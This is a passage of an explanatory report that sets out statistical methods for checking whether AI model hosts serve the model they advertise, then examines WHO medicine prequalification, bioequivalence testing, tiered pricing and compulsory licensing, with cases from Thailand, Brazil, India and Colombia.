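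Even an accurate test can lead to many false accusations if cheating is rare. Zhang and colleagues' fingerprinting method wrongly flagged 3% of honest offerings and missed 5% of swaps when they tried it on models they ran themselves. At those error rates, about 78% of flagged hosts are guilty if 10% of all hosts cheat, but only 24% are if 1% cheat. A failed check is therefore a reason to investigate rather than proof of fraud.

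### Comparing refusal rates

A buyer who cares about safeguards can compare refusal rates directly. Suppose the reference copy refuses 90 of 100 harmful test prompts and the host's version refuses 78. The combined refusal rate is 168 out of 200, or 0.84. If the two versions were equally likely to refuse, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.84 × 0.16 × (1/100 + 1/100)), or about 0.052, and a gap as large as the observed 0.12 would arise by chance about 2% of the time (z = 0.12/0.052 ≈ 2.3, p ≈ 0.02). The true drop could plausibly be from 2 to 22 percentage points.

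This calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent, but both versions received the same prompts. Kaya uses a paired test, which counts only the prompts on which the versions differ. If the host's version complied with 12 prompts that the reference refused, and none changed the other way, the exact p-value would be about 0.0005. If 22 prompts changed from refusal to compliance and 10 changed back, it would be about 0.05. Some changes in both directions are normal. Kaya found that even 8-bit copies with no clear overall shift received a different label on 3% to 10% of prompts.

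A buyer who compares many hosts will also get false alarms. One price tracker listed 22 hosts for a DeepSeek model. If all 22 were honest and the buyer tested each at a threshold of p = 0.05, the chance of flagging at least one would be 1 − 0.95²², or about 68%. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by 22, which gives 0.0023. The host in the example would then pass the independent test, so the buyer should retest it with new prompts before accusing it.

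Tests that use few prompts often miss small changes in a model's refusal rate. Suppose the tested model refuses 90% of harmful prompts, but the host sends a tenth of requests to a cheaper model that refuses only 40%. The overall refusal rate falls to 85%, and a comparison using 100 prompts has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the drop. Raising that chance to 80% takes nearly 700 prompts.

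Testing with more prompts doesn't solve every problem. The refusal rate can stay at 90% while the model starts answering questions about poisons and refusing ones about paracetamol. Testers can learn little from English prompts about how the model behaves in Hausa. A host that recognises the test prompts could send them to the proper model and give users a different one. The host could also change its model the day after the test.

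A test that finds no difference between two versions doesn't prove they are the same, because it may have been too small to detect one. To show that they are effectively the same, a tester has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that the real difference is smaller. Regulators use similar reasoning to judge whether generic medicines are bioequivalent. Kaya's limit was 5 percentage points in either direction. If two identical versions each refuse 90% of prompts, an unpaired comparison would need about 620 prompts to have a 90% chance of ruling out a 5-point drop. The same number would give an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point change in either direction.

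## How does WHO prequalification assure the quality of cheap medicines?

WHO has prequalified medicines since 2001. It reviews the evidence for a medicine, inspects the factory and publishes a list of the products that pass. Large donors buy from this list, so manufacturers have a strong reason to apply.

### Cheap HIV medicines that few regulators could judge

In 2000, a year of brand-name HIV treatment cost more than $10,000 in rich countries, far more than most African patients could pay. In February 2001, the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered the charity Médecins Sans Frontières a three-drug combination for $350 per patient per year.

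The low price was of little use to buyers who couldn't tell whether the tablets worked. HIV tablets that deliver too little of the drug can let the virus become resistant, and patients and nurses can't identify them by looking. Many regulators in the countries that needed the tablets lacked the staff or laboratories to assess them. Most donors relied on quality checks by UNICEF, Médecins Sans Frontières and a non-profit supplier, according to Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification*.

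As more Indian generics came onto the market, UN member states asked WHO to evaluate them. WHO started the medicines programme in 2001, at first for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. It already had a model for this, having advised UNICEF on which vaccines to buy since 1987.

WHO's list of prequalified medicines is advice to buyers, and WHO cannot license or ban a medicine. Nearly every country still requires its own regulator to authorise a prequalified product before anyone can sell it there.

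### The invitation and the dossier

A manufacturer can apply for prequalification only if WHO has invited applications for that medicine, and WHO invites them only for medicines that its health programmes consider a priority. Each invitation names an active ingredient, a strength and a form, such as a tablet or syrup, and any manufacturer of a matching product can apply. Some invitations stay open for years.

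The manufacturer then sends a dossier covering what the medicine contains, how the factory makes it, whether it survives storage in high heat and whether the label explains how to use it safely. WHO staff first check that the dossier is complete, aiming to finish within 30 days. Assessors then review the evidence and send the manufacturer questions, often in several rounds.

Many of these assessors work for regulators in poorer countries. WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026) reports that 67% of assessors in recent assessment sessions came from low- and middle-income countries. They review dossiers alongside more experienced colleagues and take that experience back to their own agencies.

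WHO also prequalifies active ingredients separately, so a tablet manufacturer can choose among several approved suppliers and switch if one raises its price or runs short.

### Testing whether a generic matches the original

According to the Rethink Priorities overview by Leow, Hu and Hird, most medicines that go through prequalification are generics, and WHO assesses their bioequivalence to the original. The original manufacturer has already shown in clinical trials that the drug works, so the generic manufacturer only has to show that its product gets about as much of the drug into the blood at about the same speed.

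In a typical study, a few dozen healthy volunteers take both products on separate occasions, far enough apart for the first dose to leave the body. Staff measure the drug in blood samples taken over the hours after each dose, and use the results to calculate each volunteer's total exposure to the drug and its peak concentration. For both measures, they estimate the average ratio of the generic to the original, with a 90% confidence interval showing how uncertain that estimate is.

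The generic passes if the whole interval lies between 80% and 125%. The upper limit is 125% rather than 120% because the rule treats the two products symmetrically. If a generic delivers 80% as much as the original, the original delivers 125% as much as the generic.

An interval of 88% to 103% passes, but one of 78% to 104% fails, even though its best estimate of about 90% is well inside the limits, because the study has not ruled out that the generic delivers 22% less of the drug than the original. The generic may still be fine, and a larger study could show it. If the average and the variation between volunteers stayed the same, about 50% more volunteers would narrow the interval enough to pass.

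The second product would have passed an ordinary test for a difference, because its interval includes 100%. Under the bioequivalence rule, a small study is more likely to fail because it produces a wide interval, so manufacturers have a reason to collect enough evidence.

The rule's limits apply to the confidence interval for how much drug reaches the blood, and the amount in each tablet has to meet a separate specification. The rule therefore doesn't allow a generic to contain 20% less drug than the original, as people sometimes think. A generic that delivered only 80% as much drug to the blood as the original would have at most a 5% chance of passing.

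### Inspecting the factory and the trial site

A bioequivalence study usually tests tablets from a single batch, so it provides little evidence about the tablets the factory will make next year. WHO therefore inspects the factory to see whether it can make the same product every time. The inspectors read production records, watch the production line and interview staff. They also visit the research companies that run bioequivalence studies, because fabricated blood results could make a bad tablet look good.

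In 2025, WHO inspectors visited 64 sites that make medicines or their ingredients and six that run bioequivalence studies. Inspectors agree the dates with the company beforehand, which gives a badly run factory time to prepare. If another trusted regulator has recently inspected a site, WHO may review that regulator's findings instead of going there. Across all product types, it did 50 of its 186 inspections in 2025 this way.

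If the dossier and inspections are satisfactory, WHO adds the medicine to its list, with the manufacturer's name and the approved factories. Tablets the company makes at any other factory are not prequalified. After a full assessment, WHO also publishes summaries of its review and inspections. According to its *Prequalification Procedures and Fees*, WHO agrees the wording with the manufacturer and leaves out trade secrets and the inspectors' individual observations. A buyer can see that a factory passed, but not every fault the inspectors found.

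### Checks after listing

Manufacturers often change their products after approval, for example by buying an ingredient from a cheaper supplier. They have to report relevant changes to WHO, which aims to respond within 45 to 90 days, depending on the type of change. In 2025, WHO reviewed more than 500 changes to medicines and active ingredients. It also requalified 75 products by checking that these older listings still met current requirements.

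WHO also samples medicines in the field and sends inspectors back to factories. Rethink Priorities found references to repeat inspections every three to five years but could not establish how often they happen. If a product no longer meets the standard, WHO can suspend it or take it off the list.

### Why manufacturers apply

Prequalification is voluntary, but manufacturers have an incentive to apply because most large donors and UN agencies will buy a medicine only if WHO has prequalified it or a regulator with high standards, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has approved it. These buyers include the Global Fund, which pays for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria programmes. The rules for vaccines are often stricter, and UNICEF and the vaccine alliance Gavi normally accept only prequalified ones.

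Donors spent about $3.5 billion in 2016 in the market that prequalification opens, according to an external assessment published by WHO (2019). Vaccines accounted for $2.1 billion of this, medicines for about $1 billion and diagnostic tests for $0.3 billion. These figures are approximate because the consultants extrapolated them from an analysis of 2014 data. They exclude purchases by governments and private buyers, some of whom also use the list of prequalified products.

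Prequalification matters most for diseases that are rare in rich countries. A company with a new malaria tablet has little reason to seek approval in Europe, where it would sell few. About 90% of the donor market by value for malaria medicines and standard tuberculosis treatment relied on prequalification alone. For HIV medicines, the share was only 21%, and another 51% consisted of prequalified products that a stringent regulator had also approved.

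The number of manufacturers with a prequalified medicine rose from nine in 2003 to 72 by 2018. According to WHO, manufacturers in low- and middle-income countries now make more than 40% of prequalified medicines. Prequalification lets these companies compete for donors' orders with multinationals whose products are already approved in rich countries.

The incentive depends on donors continuing to pay. Governments don't have to follow the Global Fund's rules when they spend their own money. In 2019, as the Global Fund asked governments to cover more of the cost, staff of Médecins Sans Frontières warned that countries with weak regulators could end up buying lower-quality medicines.

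### Relying on other regulators

If a regulator that WHO trusts has already approved a medicine, the manufacturer can apply for an abridged assessment, which is faster and cheaper because WHO does not repeat all of the regulator's work. WHO used to rely on a group of "stringent" regulators, mostly in rich countries. It is replacing that group with WHO Listed Authorities, which qualify through a performance evaluation. By the end of 2025, the list had 41 authorities covering 38 countries, including Indonesia.

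Buyers also rely on the FDA directly. The US HIV programme, PEPFAR, buys medicines that have the FDA's tentative approval, which means they meet the FDA's standards but cannot yet be sold in the United States, usually because of a patent. Tentative approval gives manufacturers access to PEPFAR's large orders, but manufacturers interviewed for the 2019 assessment said prequalification had advantages too. WHO approved a change of ingredient supplier in about six months, compared with about two years at the FDA. Faster approval matters to generic companies because they compete by continuing to cut their costs after launch.

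When patients need a medicine that nobody has prequalified or approved, the Global Fund can ask WHO for an Expert Review Panel, in which independent experts weigh the risk of using the product against the risk of leaving patients without it. Their advice is time-limited and does not replace a full assessment. In 2025, the panel for medicines carried out 20 reviews, including some of malaria medicines for children.

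WHO's collaborative registration procedure, launched in 2013, helps national regulators rely on WHO's work. With the manufacturer's consent, WHO gives a national regulator the dossier and its full assessment and inspection reports, which are more detailed than the published summaries. The regulator still makes its own decision but aims to reach it within 90 days. By December 2025, 69 national regulators and one regional group had joined the scheme for medicines and vaccines, and all versions of the procedure together had produced 1,712 registrations.

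Rethink Priorities estimates that a full national review takes about two years without this help. Kenya's reviews averaged 33 months in 2022, against a target of two years. Regulators in the collaborative scheme also often miss their 90-day target. In 2025, they registered 53% of prequalified products in that time, down from 69% the year before.

Part of the difference in speed may come from the products rather than the procedure, since a medicine that has passed WHO's review has a better dossier than most. One study that Rethink Priorities cites found that being on WHO's list had no significant effect on how quickly Ghana and Kenya registered HIV medicines, although its sample was small. If that finding holds more widely, the time saving comes from sharing the detailed reports, and a public list alone would save much less time.

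WHO regards prequalification as temporary and expects it to become less important as more national regulators become able to do the work themselves. In 2025, Ethiopia's regulator became the ninth in Africa to reach the level that WHO considers stable and well-functioning.

### Fees and waiting times

By the end of 2025, WHO's lists contained nearly 1,750 health products, and the programme had prequalified 759 medicines and active ingredients since it began. The programme costs little relative to the market it serves. Rethink Priorities estimated the annual budget for all types of product at $30 million to $40 million in 2022, or roughly 1% of the $3.5 billion that donors spent. About half of the budget came from Unitaid, an international health funder, 20% from the Gates Foundation and 30% from manufacturers' fees.

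When WHO announced that it would begin charging fees to prequalify medicines, public health advocates worried about the effect on access, New (2013) reported in *WHO Now Charging Fees For Drug Prequalification, Raising Access Fears*. WHO introduced a broader fee system in 2017, which it expected to raise about $20 million a year, half of the programme's operating costs, according to RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists. It has since collected $144 million, or about $16 million a year. WHO waived some fees during the COVID-19 pandemic, and some manufacturers paid late or not at all. It plans to introduce a new fee model in January 2028.

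The table compares the fees and times for full and abridged assessments of a finished medicine. The times in the last row come from *Navigating Complexity to Improve Global Access* (Urli Hodges, Crissman and colleagues, 2022), a study of 26 products, including vaccines and diagnostic tests.

| | Full assessment | Abridged assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Application fee | $27,500 | $6,600 |
| Annual fee | $22,000 | $5,500 |
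| WHO's target for its own review | 270 days | 100 days |
| Average time from dossier to listing (Urli Hodges and colleagues) | About 17 months | About 6 months |

A full assessment followed by four annual fees costs a manufacturer $115,500. If the medicine brings in $1 million a year in sales, that is 2.3% of five years' sales. If it brings in $50,000 a year, the fees are 46% of sales, and the manufacturer may decide not to apply. WHO can waive the annual fee for products that make little profit, such as many tuberculosis medicines and medicines for children. In 2022, it waived about $1.5 million in fees for medicines. Rethink Priorities found no independent evaluation of whether the remaining fees keep manufacturers from applying.

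WHO's fees may also be a small part of what a manufacturer spends on prequalification. The bioequivalence study, the dossier and sometimes factory improvements can cost much more.

WHO's director of prequalification said that parts of Urli Hodges and colleagues' report contained "misrepresentations and factual errors", according to Devex, an international development news site. The researchers stood by their recommendations. But their figure for full assessments is close to WHO's own median for 2025, which was 473 days, or about 15 and a half months. WHO took a median of 175 of those days, so most of the wait was probably for manufacturers to answer questions and collect missing data. Hiring more assessors would therefore shorten only part of the process.

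Some reviews are unusually fast. In 2025, WHO prequalified the first versions of lenacapavir, a medicine that prevents HIV infection, in 36 days, and Zambia approved it in 12 working days. WHO and Zambia both relied on earlier reviews by other regulators, and these times do not include those reviews.

### Did prequalification lower prices?

The 2019 assessment estimated that every dollar spent on prequalification contributed to savings of $30 to $40. The consultants looked at how far prices fell after prequalified products from manufacturers in developing countries entered the market. A budget of $35 million a year would imply savings of $1.05 billion to $1.4 billion, without which donors would have paid 30% to 40% more for their $3.5 billion of products. A difference of that size is plausible for markets where cheap generics replaced expensive brands.

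It is much harder to show that prequalification caused the savings. Prices also fell because donors placed larger orders, ingredients became cheaper and some companies were licensed to make patented medicines. The assessment acknowledges that other organisations contributed, but its ratio does not separate their share. If a treatment costs $100 before a prequalified generic arrives and $40 afterwards, but would have fallen to $60 anyway, prequalification accounts for a third of the drop. If the same were true of the whole market, each dollar would have saved $10 to $13. That would still be an excellent return, so the case for the programme does not depend on the higher figure.

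The assessment also estimated that the savings might have given about 400 million more patients a year access to health products, assuming donors spent all of the savings on more of the same kinds of products. The figure is better read as an estimate of what the savings could buy than as a count of people treated.

The evidence came from parties with an interest in the result. Unitaid, one of the programme's main funders, commissioned the assessment. The consultants interviewed 41 people from manufacturers, regulators and buyers with experience of prequalification, but no patients. The savings estimate relied on prices, which are harder to bias than opinions, but the consultants still had to choose what to compare those prices with.

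### Are prequalified medicines better?

The 2019 assessment judged quality by donors' purchasing rules and interviewees' opinions. The interviewees trusted prequalified products, despite occasional reports of problems. This shows that the list has a good reputation, which matters because buyers would ignore a list they didn't trust, but not how often prequalified tablets fail laboratory tests.

A more direct method is to buy prequalified and other versions of the same medicine from the same pharmacies and test both. A lower failure rate among the prequalified versions would help buyers choose, but it would not prove that prequalification had improved them. Well-run companies are more likely to apply, and their medicines might have been better anyway. Transport and storage could also explain the difference, if donors' supplies travel in cooler trucks and spend less time on the shelf.

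Researchers could reduce the first problem by testing a company's products before and after it applied for prequalification. Comparing its prequalified products with its other products would be less informative, because companies often make both on the same production lines, and the 2019 assessment found that improvements made for WHO also benefited the other products. The two groups could therefore have similar failure rates even if prequalification had improved both.

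Whether prequalification improves factories or only identifies those that were already good may not matter much to a clinic choosing between two boxes of tablets, because the list would help it avoid bad factories either way. It matters more to a donor deciding whether to fund prequalification, because identifying good factories does not by itself increase their number.

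## What did tiered pricing and compulsory licensing do for access and quality?

Prequalification helps buyers choose among cheap medicines, but it can't help if a patent stops anyone from making a cheap version. The patent holder can sell its own product for less in poorer countries, which is called tiered pricing. If it doesn't, a government can issue a compulsory licence that lets another company make the medicine. Tiered pricing doesn't change the product, but the price often stays well above what generic companies would charge. Compulsory licences have led to some very large price cuts, but buyers then need someone to check the new supplier's medicine.

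### How a seller sets different prices

A company without competitors makes the most profit by following a simple rule:

price = cost / (1 − 1/elasticity)

Cost here means the cost of making one more unit. Elasticity measures how strongly demand falls as the price rises. At an elasticity of 3, raising the price by 1% reduces sales by about 3%. Suppose a treatment costs $10 to make. In a rich country with an elasticity of 1.25, the most profitable price is $10 / (1 − 1/1.25), or $50. In a poor country with an elasticity of 3, it is $10 / (1 − 1/3), or $15.

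The rule works because a small price cut from either price gains the company nothing. At $15, the company earns $5 on each treatment, so a 1% cut, or 15 cents, reduces that margin by 3% and brings in about 3% more patients. At $50, a 1% cut reduces the margin by 1.25% and brings in about 1.25% more patients.

The company still makes a profit at $15, so it doesn't need to be generous to offer tiered pricing, but the $15 packs have to stay out of the $50 market. *Barriers for Access to New Medicines* explains that this would be difficult within Europe, where goods move freely and governments often compare their prices with those of other countries.

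Tiered pricing rarely causes quality problems, because the cheaper packs usually come from the same producer as the expensive ones. Regulators have already assessed the medicine, so it doesn't need a new bioequivalence study. The packaging may differ, though. *A win-win solution* (Moon, Jambert and colleagues, 2011) describes how the British company GSK sold one vaccine in two-dose vials to Gavi and in one-dose vials to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which helped it charge them different prices.

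### Why the poor can still be priced out

The rule treats a country as a single market, but many middle-income countries have a small rich minority and a very poor majority. Flynn, Hollis and Palmedo (2009), in *An Economic Justification for Open Access to Essential Medicine Patents*, calculated what a company would charge for HIV medicine in South Africa and Norway if patients paid for it themselves and would spend up to 5% of their income on it. They assumed that HIV was equally common at every income level and that the medicine cost almost nothing to make.

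| Share of patients who can pay | Yearly price, South Africa | Revenue, South Africa | Yearly price, Norway | Revenue, Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,481 | $815 million | $4,864 | $1.2 million |
| 20% | $396 | $436 million | $2,683 | $1.3 million |
| 50% | $92 | $253 million | $1,971 | $2.5 million |
| 80% | $46 | $202 million | $1,468 | $2.9 million |
| 100% | $18 | $99 million | $881 | $2.2 million |

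The company earns the most by charging about the same price in South Africa ($1,481) as in Norway ($1,468), although only the richest tenth of South African patients can pay it, compared with 80% of Norwegian patients. Cutting the South African price to $396 would double the number of patients who can pay but reduce revenue by nearly half. On the same assumptions, the price that earns the most would reach 60% of patients in the United States and half of those in Venezuela.

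These results come from a model, and real companies often face a different kind of buyer. Governments and donors buy much of the HIV medicine used in poorer countries, and they can bargain for all their patients at once. But Flynn and colleagues note that discounts for government clinics can miss working people who earn too much to use those clinics and too little to pay the private price. This group can be large. Moon and colleagues report that more than 70% of the market for tuberculosis medicines in India and the Philippines was private.

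### Tiered prices and generic competition

Moon and colleagues reviewed a decade of prices for medicines and vaccines in developing countries. One analysis they cite covered more than 7,000 purchases of HIV medicines between 2002 and 2007. For 15 of 18 medicines, the tiered price was 23% to 498% higher than the generic price. Another comparison used only generics that WHO had prequalified, and these were cheaper for 27 of 30 products. Buyers could therefore usually get the lower price without accepting a medicine whose quality had not been checked.

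Tiered prices also tended to stay the same until a competitor arrived. From 2002 to 2009, the American company Abbott charged African countries and the world's least developed countries $500 per patient per year for the HIV medicine lopinavir/ritonavir. In August 2009 a generic became available at $470, and within weeks Abbott cut its price to $440.

The Swiss company Novartis offered a malaria treatment "at cost" for $2.40 and kept that price for five years. The price fell to $1.80 after donors could buy a generic, and to $1.50 after a rival treatment appeared at $1.00. Production costs may have fallen in the meantime, but buyers could not independently check the "at cost" claim.

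Countries outside the lowest tier could pay much more. Honduras paid $7,775 per patient for lopinavir/ritonavir in 2006, about six times as much as Brazil, although its income per person was a quarter of Brazil's. Brazil had a larger market and could credibly threaten to issue a compulsory licence. Countries with greater need didn't reliably get lower prices either. Bristol-Myers Squibb charged southern African countries, which had the world's highest HIV rates, $547 for a medicine that it sold to other developing countries for $412.

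Some of Moon's co-authors worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, which campaigns for generic competition. But bias can't easily explain the price comparisons, and the review also describes cases where tiered pricing did better.

*Profits First, Health Second* reports that the American company Gilead later charged $84,000 for a course of the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir in the United States and $900 in Egypt, India and Pakistan. Generic companies could have sold it at a profit for $150 to $300. The same article notes that 94% of the evaluations of 53 company programmes to reduce prices were of low or very low quality. There is therefore much better evidence of what companies charged than of how many more patients they reached.

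### The case for tiering in vaccines

Tiered pricing does better when competition is unlikely. Eli Lilly sold two medicines for drug-resistant tuberculosis at reduced prices, and generic companies did not undercut it. The programme that bought the medicines approved fewer than 50,000 treatments between 2000 and 2008, so few manufacturers had reason to enter the market. One of the medicines, cycloserine, cost $0.14 per capsule in 2001, and its price rose to $0.59 after Lilly stopped making it.

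New vaccines often have few producers because they are hard to make and a competitor can't copy one and run a short bioequivalence study, as it could with a tablet. For GSK's pneumococcal vaccine, which protects children against a common cause of pneumonia, Gavi agreed to pay $7 per dose for about the first fifth of its supply and $3.50 after that. European buyers paid $49 to $56, and American buyers paid $71. Without tiering, the poorest countries might have waited years for a second producer.

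One estimate put the cost of making a dose at $1 to $3, and Moon and colleagues argue that competition would have lowered the price further over time. Latin American countries buying through PAHO paid $14.85, more than twice Gavi's starting price. Moon and colleagues therefore recommend tiering as a short-term measure, alongside technology transfers that let other companies start production.

The heads of Gavi and the Global Fund later promoted an international framework for tiered pricing. *Could international compulsory licensing reconcile tiered pricing of pharmaceuticals* (Ooms, Forman and colleagues, 2014) reports that civil society groups objected because they feared it would leave less room for compulsory licences and generics. The price history of lopinavir/ritonavir partly supports that worry, since Abbott's lowest-tier price fell when a cheaper generic arrived.

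### What a compulsory licence permits

TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, sets minimum standards for patent protection but lets governments override patents. IPPT's *Article 31* requires a government to consider each case on its merits, and whoever wants the licence must first try to agree reasonable terms with the patent holder. The government can waive that step in an emergency or for public, non-commercial use. The patent holder has a right to adequate payment.

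A country can issue a compulsory licence without an emergency. An emergency only removes the need to negotiate with the patent holder first. In the Doha Declaration of 2001, trade ministers confirmed that TRIPS does not prevent countries from protecting public health and that countries should interpret it in a way that promotes access to medicines.

The declaration left one practical problem unsolved. Article 31 required production under a compulsory licence to be mainly for the home market. A country without a pharmaceutical industry could issue a licence but had no company able to use it, and countries with factories could not issue licences mainly for export to it. WTO members agreed to waive the restriction for such exports in 2003, and the waiver became a permanent part of TRIPS in 2017 as Article 31bis.

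Only one export under this rule has reached patients. Rwanda told the WTO in 2007 that it wanted to import a three-drug HIV tablet. Canada then licensed the generic company Apotex to make it, and Apotex shipped the tablets in 2008 and 2009 for about 20 US cents each. Canadian law required the exported tablets to meet the same standards as medicines for Canadians, so Rwanda could rely on a strong regulator's review. The quality check worked well, but other generic companies had little reason to try the procedure because it required two governments to act and covered only a fixed quantity for one buyer.

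### Thailand, Brazil and India

Thailand issued licences for seven HIV, heart disease and cancer medicines between November 2006 and January 2008. Yamabhai, Mohara and colleagues (2011), in *Government use licenses in Thailand*, estimated that 84,158 more patients would get these medicines over five years.

That figure is partly a forecast. The researchers had actual treatment numbers from before and after the generics arrived only for HIV, which accounted for about 21,000 of the patients. They estimated how many people would need the heart medicine, and for three of the cancer medicines they assumed imports that had not yet started. Thailand also licensed the fourth cancer medicine, but suspended that licence on condition that Novartis supplied the medicine free to patients in the public scheme. The researchers also worked for the ministry that had issued the licences, so the total is best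 treated as an optimistic estimate.

Thailand's compulsory licences seem to have saved about $370 million over five years, according to a study included in the systematic review *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines*. The licences may have helped other countries too. After Thailand issued its licence, Abbott cut the annual price of lopinavir/ritonavir for 40 middle-income countries from $2,200 to $1,000 per patient.

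Thailand also faced retaliation. *Government use licenses in Thailand* (Wibulpolprasert, Chokevivat and colleagues, 2011) reports that Abbott withdrew its applications to sell seven new medicines there. The United States ended duty-free access for three Thai products, and exports of these to the US fell by $388 million within a year. Exports of the same products to the rest of the world rose by $521 million, so Thailand's overall trade did not obviously suffer, although jewellery accounted for all of the net gain.

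The licences did not certify the generics, and importers still had to register them in Thailand. Yamabhai and colleagues list fast registration among the things a successful licence needs. They measured patients reached, costs and trade, but did not compare the quality of the imported medicines with that of the originals.

Refusing a licence can also leave patients with a worse product. In 1999, Thailand's health ministry rejected a request to license the HIV medicine didanosine and asked the state manufacturer to make an unpatented powder instead of tablets. Wibulpolprasert and colleagues report that the powder was hard to take and caused stomach and bowel problems.

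In 2006, Brazil paid $580 per patient per year for the patented version of the HIV medicine efavirenz, according to *Evolution of Antiretroviral Drug Costs in Brazil*. After issuing a compulsory licence for the medicine in 2007, it imported Indian generics for less than a third of that price. WHO had prequalified the generics, so Brazil had evidence of their quality from the start. A Brazilian state laboratory later began making the medicine under the national regulator's supervision.

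Permission to make a generic doesn't guarantee a low price. In 2006, Brazil paid two to four times as much for some generic HIV medicines as other developing countries did. A licence lowers prices most when several efficient manufacturers can compete for the order.

In 2012, India licensed the local company Natco to make sorafenib, a cancer medicine patented by the German company Bayer. Bayer charged about 280,000 rupees for a month's treatment, and the licence capped Natco's price at 8,880 rupees. WHO's prequalification programme did not cover cancer medicines at the time, so patients had to rely on India's own regulator. This gave less assurance to foreign buyers who did not know how thorough the regulator's review had been.

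### Colombia's dolutegravir

Colombia's compulsory licence for the HIV medicine dolutegravir is the clearest example of how permission and quality checks work together. ViiV Healthcare charged about $1,224 per patient per year there in 2023, according to Health Policy Watch's *Colombia issues compulsory license to get key generic HIV medicine dolutegravir* (2024). PAHO could buy a generic for $44 and the Global Fund for $22.80. ViiV said its prices for countries like Colombia took account of income per person, HIV burden and the volume bought.

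Colombia issued the licence in April 2024, on terms listed in *Notes on April 23, 2024 Decision by Colombia Superintendence* (Schouten, 2024). The health ministry could import or manufacture dolutegravir for government use until 28 April 2026 at the latest, and had to pay 0.11 pesos per milligram. At one 50-milligram tablet a day, that is about 2,000 pesos a year, or roughly 46 US cents. None of the terms Schouten lists sets a standard for the tablets.

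The quality check came from how Colombia bought the drug. The health ministry reports in the Ministerio de Salud y Protección Social's *Informe de ejecución de la adquisición y distribución del medicamento dolutegravir* (2025) that it ordered through PAHO's fund, which supplied a WHO-prequalified product. Colombian law exempts such purchases from national registration. The ministry also inspected the outer packaging of every delivery and opened a sample. It rejected 10,370 of 819,346 bottles because of damage in transport. These inspections are useful for detecting shipping damage but provide little information about what is in a tablet.

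The tablets combined dolutegravir with two unpatented medicines, giving patients a complete treatment. Each bottle of 30 cost $3.10, or about $3.74 with freight, insurance and PAHO's fee. A year's treatment cost around $45, before customs, labelling and the royalty. ViiV's price of $1,224 had covered only the dolutegravir.

The cheaper tablets took a long time to reach patients. They arrived in February and March 2025, and health insurers had to start supplying them from June, more than 13 months after the decision. By 1 July, when the licence had less than a year left, the ministry had labelled only about a third of the bottles. ViiV and its Japanese partner Shionogi had challenged the licence before the Andean Community's court, which ruled in Colombia's favour on 27 April 2026, as IP Helpdesk's *Andean Court upholds Colombia’s compulsory license for HIV treatment* (2026) reports. The licence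 and the main patent expired the next day. Three cases were still open in Colombian courts, according to Public Citizen's *Colombia obtiene fallo favorable en el Tribunal Andino por la licencia obligatoria* (2026).

Generic companies were already making dolutegravir for other countries under voluntary licences, and WHO had checked the version that PAHO supplied. The compulsory licence therefore let Colombia join an existing market without finding a new manufacturer or asking anybody to assess an unfamiliar product. A country that licensed an untested local factory would have the same legal permission but would need its own regulator, WHO or another trusted agency to assess the product.

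### How the Medicines Patent Pool includes quality

The voluntary licences for dolutegravir came through the Medicines Patent Pool, a UN-backed organisation. It negotiates a licence with the patent holder, then grants sublicences to several generic companies, which compete to supply an agreed list of countries.

Its licences normally require these companies to meet the standards of WHO prequalification or of a regulator that WHO trusts. If a product has neither approval yet, the company can seek temporary clearance through the Expert Review Panel that the Global Fund also uses. A company that ignores these quality requirements can lose its right to sell the medicine. A government could attach similar conditions to a compulsory licence, but it usually relies on its medicines laws and purchasing rules to ensure quality.

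Medicines Patent Pool (2026) says it supervises the contracts by meeting the generic companies every quarter, reporting to the patent holders, checking packaging and watching for medicines being diverted to countries outside the agreement. These checks protect the patent holder's sales as well as patients. The Pool also helps companies with product development and registration. Some voluntary licences include the original maker's technical know-how and samples of its product for bioequivalence studies. A compulsory licence permits use of the patent but usually provides neither.

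Ten years after the 2014 dolutegravir licence, 24 million people in low- and middle-income countries were taking treatments that included the medicine, according to the Medicines Patent Pool's *The agreement has seen expanded access to HIV treatment dolutegravir for millions*. The Pool is reporting on its own success, and some of those people would probably have received the medicine anyway through tiered prices or compulsory licences. But with so many people taking it, it is hard to argue that requiring approved products kept generic companies away.

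The main weakness is that the patent holder decides which countries the licence covers. ViiV left Colombia and many other middle-income countries out of the licence for adults, so patients there could not get a generic that WHO had already found acceptable. The same problem has come up with lenacapavir, a newer HIV medicine that WHO prequalified in 2025. MSF (2026) reported in August that Gilead and PAHO had not announced an agreement on price or supply that would let Colombia buy it through PAHO.

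### Do compulsory licences discourage research?

After Colombia's decision, ViiV Healthcare (2024) argued that compulsory licences discourage innovation and shift the cost of developing medicines onto other countries. The point about costs is largely right, since a royalty of 46 cents per patient per year contributes very little to research. But richer countries also pay a larger share under tiered pricing. The dispute is about how small a poorer country's share can be, and whether the company or the government sets it.

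Flynn and colleagues reply that in very unequal countries, exclusive rights do patients a lot of harm relative to the research those rights fund. If ability to pay falls steadily from the richest people to the poorest, the benefit lost by those who are priced out equals about half of the company's profit. If a few people are rich and most are poor, the loss is about as large as the profit. They also cite the economist F. M. Scherer, who found that letting poor countries use generics would mean fewer future medicines for rich countries but would most likely leave the world better off overall.

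Their claim that developing countries provide only a negligible incentive for research is less convincing. In their model, South Africa brings in $815 million a year and Norway only $2.9 million, because South Africa has far more patients. A company might well notice the loss of the South African market. The argument is stronger for medicines that also sell widely in rich countries, where companies can recover most of their research costs.

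For diseases found mainly in poor countries, companies have no rich market where they can make up for low revenue. Patents therefore give them little incentive to research these diseases, and compulsory licences could weaken that incentive further. Flynn and colleagues accept that this research needs other funding, such as prizes or public money.

Studies of how companies responded to compulsory licences have reached mixed results. Yamabhai and colleagues cite some that suggest the licences hinder innovation. They also cite a study of six American licences on medicines in the 1980s and 1990s, which found no decline in patenting or other inventive activity by the affected companies. Another study they cite found no harm to pharmaceutical innovation from Canada's extensive licensing policy. The American result is somewhat reassuring, because a licence in such a large market should hurt a company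 more than one in Colombia. But six licences are a small sample, and companies might cut research if they expected many countries to license each important new medicine soon after launch.

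## Where did quality assurance for medicines fail?

Brazil and Colombia could buy cheap generics with some confidence because WHO had already checked them. But in 2004, three years after its medicines programme began, WHO discovered that it had listed several HIV medicines based on unreliable trials. Other failures had less to do with WHO's work, because it never checked most medicines in poorer countries.

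### HIV medicines with unreliable trials

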